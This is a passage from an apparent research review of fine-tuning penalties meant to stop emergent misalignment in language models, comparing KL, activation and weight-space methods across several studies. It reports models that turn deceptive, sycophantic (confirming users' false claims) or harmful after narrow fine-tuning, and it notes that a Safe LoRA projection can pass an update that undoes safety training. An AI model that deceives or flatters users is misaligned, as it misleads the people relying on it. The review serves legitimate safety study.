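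The base model's scores can't confirm this explanation, because they are near zero on both tasks. An exact-match score of zero can mean that the model gives the right answer a very low probability, or that it tends to put the answer in a full sentence. A direct test would compare the base model's probabilities for the correct answers, token by token. If the explanation is right, these probabilities should be far higher in Faroese.

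A rough calculation shows that low base probabilities alone may not block learning. Suppose the loss for one token is −log μ plus 0.1 times the KL divergence, where μ is the tuned model's probability of the required token. If the base probability is one in a million, the loss is smallest at μ = 0.69 for reverse KL and μ = 0.91 for forward KL. With five such tokens in an answer, the model would still be right 15% of the time with reverse KL and 62% with forward KL. An accuracy of 0–1% would require more improbable tokens, a stronger effective penalty or optimization difficulties. If the software sums the KL over a 50-token answer but averages the ordinary loss, the effective strength is 5 instead of 0.1, and the best μ drops to 0.02 for reverse KL and 0.17 for forward KL. The paper's formula for the penalty doesn't specify whether the KL is summed or averaged, or which direction of KL is used.

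Across the four harmful datasets, the model's rate of misaligned answers before training is at best a loose guide to how much a KL penalty obstructs learning. The 7B model initially gave misaligned answers to 3.0% of the code questions, 1.9% of the security questions, 0.2% of the medical questions and none of the legal questions. If these rates determined the penalty's effect, code should have kept the largest share of its narrow misalignment, but the medical data kept 69%, compared with 50% for code, 39% for security and 38% for law.

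RL on school math problems fits the explanation even less well. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 66% of the problems before training and 91% after RL without a penalty, averaged over three seeds. If we count only whether answers are right or wrong, that improvement requires a reverse KL of just 0.17 nats. With a KL penalty of 0.1, final accuracy was still 88%, but with a penalty of 1.0 it was only 61%. The reward also depended on the answer's format, and the base model may have been much less likely to produce that format than the correct number.

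Base probabilities could also influence which unrelated questions receive harmful answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions, before any instruction tuning. The two models' harmlessness scores on each question had an average correlation of about 0.3, which would account for roughly 9% of the variation. Activations on the questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation. The model's state before fine-tuning therefore matters, but the training data must explain much of the rest.

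### Which prompts the penalty should cover

Because Kaczér and colleagues computed KL on the fine-tuning data, their penalty did not directly measure changes in answers to unrelated questions. A model with two trained parameters shows why the penalty can still help, and why it also interferes with learning the narrow task.

Suppose a model's log-odds of answering harmfully are w₀ + w₁ on medical prompts and w₀ on all others. The base model answers harmfully 1% of the time on both. To reach 99% on medical prompts, w₀ + w₁ has to rise by 9.2. The update with the smallest Euclidean norm raises w₀ and w₁ by 4.6 each, which also makes half of the answers to other prompts harmful. Raising w₁ alone would leave those answers unchanged, but the squared distance from the base model would be twice as large.

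A KL penalty on medical prompts depends only on the sum w₀ + w₁, so it is the same for the broad solution and the narrow one. It can only reduce the total change. If it limits the rise to 6.9, still split evenly between w₀ and w₁, harmful answers fall from 99% to 91% on medical prompts and from 50% to 24% elsewhere. A KL penalty on other prompts discourages changes in w₀ but not in w₁.

Real models may have the same imbalance. According to a summary by Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment requires a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. A penalty on weight distance would then favor the general misalignment it was meant to prevent. Neither study compared here includes such a penalty, so this remains a prediction.

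Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, applied the KL penalty to other prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and gave each defense about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The best trade-offs between learning the medical behavior and staying aligned elsewhere came from a KL penalty on these examples and from DPO, which trains the model to prefer aligned answers over misaligned ones. Just mixing the examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight restored alignment but hurt performance on the narrow task.

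That seems to contradict the success of mixed-in safety data in the Qwen2.5 experiments, where a 5% share was about 270 examples, nearly the same number. The choice of examples probably explains the difference. Kaczér's team drew theirs from a broad instruction dataset, and even a random selection worked fairly well. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing in a more diverse safety dataset than from their first one. A KL penalty may depend less on the quality of the answers, because it is zero at the base model whatever the answers are. Ordinary training on the same answers also teaches their style and flaws.

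The team's second experiment tested sycophancy, here meaning agreement with users who are wrong. The team trained Gemma-2b-it on data that included math problems and users who proposed correct answers, but no users who proposed incorrect ones. The model got better at math but also began to confirm false claims, including ones about medicine and capital cities. To try to prevent this, the team used examples in which an assistant corrects mistakes about capitals.

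A KL penalty on the protective examples worked fairly well, and so did a penalty on changes in the model's activations on them at every layer. The second result is further evidence that the flat LDIFS results don't rule out activation penalties in general. Removing the part of each training gradient that lies along the gradient on the protective examples worked best, but with six seeds, the uncertainty was large for every method.

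Examples in the alignment data protected mainly against mistakes in related areas. In the sycophancy experiment, the training problems were about greatest common divisors, and only examples on that topic prevented sycophancy about it. So a developer who uses a KL penalty on alignment data still has to guess where unwanted behavior will appear.

### Projecting the update onto a safety subspace

Safe LoRA restricts the weights instead of the outputs. It subtracts a pretrained model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version, and projects the LoRA update onto the directions in which the two differ. In both experiments by Azarbal and colleagues, it did worse than most other methods. They suspect that those directions were the wrong ones for sycophancy. The difference between the two models may represent refusals well, but instruction tuning probably makes models more sycophantic.

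Projecting weight updates onto a subspace can also let harmful updates through, because a subspace contains the reverse of each of its directions. If V is the weight change from safety training, the update −V completely undoes that training but lies in the same subspace, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The projection can remove changes unrelated to safety training while keeping the most damaging ones. A KL penalty on alignment prompts would increase under −V because that update changes the model's answers.

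O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for alignment data and task data in perpendicular subspaces, performed so badly that the team left it out of its plots. Perpendicular weight updates can still affect the same outputs, as in the example with two numbers, where raising either w₀ or w₁ changed the medical answers.

### Keeping an image model accurate on unfamiliar images

Researchers also use closeness penalties to preserve accuracy on images unlike the fine-tuning data. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several versions of CLIP on ImageNet and tested them on four altered versions of it, which include paintings and sketches. Their method penalizes the squared difference between the outputs of the tuned and base models on randomly distorted training images. A second term encourages the tuned model to give the same prediction for an image before and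 after distortion.

Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, then the average on the altered versions.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.3 / 49.8 | 68.3 / 59.4 | 59.8 / 43.6 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 76.2 / 45.4 | 81.3 / 54.1 | 76.2 / 41.6 |
| L2-SP (weights) | 77.6 / 47.5 | 75.5 / 62.4 | 64.4 / 42.4 |
| LDIFS (activations) | 77.3 / 50.1 | 81.4 / 60.5 | 76.4 / 41.7 |
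| Yuan's method (outputs) | 79.0 / 52.2 | 83.3 / 63.0 | 76.9 / 46.3 |

The output penalty gave the best results on both measures in all three networks and in a larger one. But part of the gain came from a term for consistent predictions, which doesn't involve the base model. In ViT-B/32, that term alone raised accuracy on altered images from 45.4% to 48.5%. LDIFS and L2-SP didn't have it, and LDIFS compared activations on the original images. A fair comparison of distances would compute the activation and output penalties on the same distorted images, and would either include the consistency term in every method or leave it out of all of them.

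Results on wildlife photos suggest that the penalties do more than preserve old abilities. At camera locations that were not in the training data, the ViT-B/16 base model was right only 15% of the time. Standard fine-tuning reached 64%, LDIFS 74% and the output penalty 78%. The base model could barely do this task, so there was little ability to preserve. Its features must have helped the network learn a solution that works at new locations.

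### Are equal distances comparable?

Yuan and colleagues also tried to compare the spaces directly. They moved CLIP by equal amounts along ten random directions in weight space, feature space, logit space (the raw class scores) and output space, which they call function space. Moving it in function space did the least damage, and they concluded that the other three distances are imperfect substitutes for distance in function space.

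The steps weren't meaningfully equal across the four spaces. In one comparison, they ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 in features, logits and outputs, but were 0.0004 in the weights. The team chose that value to make the changes in performance comparable, so the size of the damage can't show whether weights are more fragile. A caption in the paper instead gives the step size as 2% of the norm of the weights. In another comparison, the step was 0.0004 in all four spaces.

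The same number still doesn't represent the same distance in two spaces, because how much a weight step changes the outputs depends on the direction, input and model. Even within one space, the number depends on the units, as in the earlier tenfold rescaling.

Small output steps are also harmless almost by definition. If the outputs are probabilities, changing them by 0.0004 can alter the predicted class only when the top two classes are within about 0.0006 of each other. There is no such limit on how a weight step of the same nominal size can affect predictions.

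To compare penalties that measure distance in different spaces, one can vary the strength of each, plot performance on the new task against performance on everything else, and compare the curves where performance on the new task is equal. Kaczér and colleagues plotted general against narrow misalignment in this way. The CLIP tables show each method at only one strength. For ViT-B/16, L2-SP was clearly at a different point on its curve from the other methods, with accuracy on ordinary images 5.8 points lower than standard fine-tuning.

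### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Several studies from 2026 cast doubt on how common emergent misalignment is and how well the usual questions measure it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) met this standard on both seeds, and three more models met it on one.

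This weakens the code results of Kaczér's team, which come from models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their 7B model gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of general questions after training on insecure code and 1.3% after training on secure code, so the penalties had little to prevent. The advice datasets are a much better test because they produced misaligned answers at rates of 20% to 26%, compared with at most 0.3% after training on good advice in the same fields.

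Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appears late, after the models have mostly learned to write insecure code. In seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had 93% of the final skill on average and 75% in the worst case. "Safe" here means that the difference from the secure-code model wasn't statistically significant, so a small rise in misalignment could have gone unnoticed. Still, early stopping needs no second model or alignment data, so a KL penalty should have to outperform it. Kaczér's team didn't include early stopping in their comparison.

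*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty that weakens during training to prevent subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem unrelated to the trait. The timing and strength of the penalty affect the balance between learning the task and suppressing the trait. Emergent misalignment usually begins late in training, when a penalty like this would be weakest.

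Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased as the loss on the training data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't clearly improve alignment at the same loss. Any penalty that slows learning will therefore appear to prevent misalignment, which is another reason to compare methods at equal performance on the narrow task.

Surface features of the data can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, returning to the risky data made the model misaligned again. Experiments that mix in safety data need the same control, since longer or differently formatted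 answers could account for some of the protection.

Even a reliable misalignment rate can miss changes in specific behaviors. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They also asked the models the eight questions that Kaczér's team used. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behavior, on a scale where 0 means no change from the base model and 1 means the worst possible rate. Training on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Deception rose in every model, yet it was the behavior that the eight questions predicted worst. A penalty that brings the usual rate close to zero may therefore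 do little to reduce some behaviors.

The increase, averaged over all behaviors, ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. The largest model had 70 billion weights, so this doesn't contradict the pattern that Schreiber and Goldstein found above 200 billion. Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed.

The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to which weights were trained. LoRA trained the feed-forward matrices in all 64 layers but attention matrices in only 16. The other 48 layers use a different mechanism to move information between positions, which the adapters left frozen. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this limited what fine-tuning could change. If so, the model isn't necessarily resistant to emergent misalignment, and training the frozen parts as well would be a simple test.
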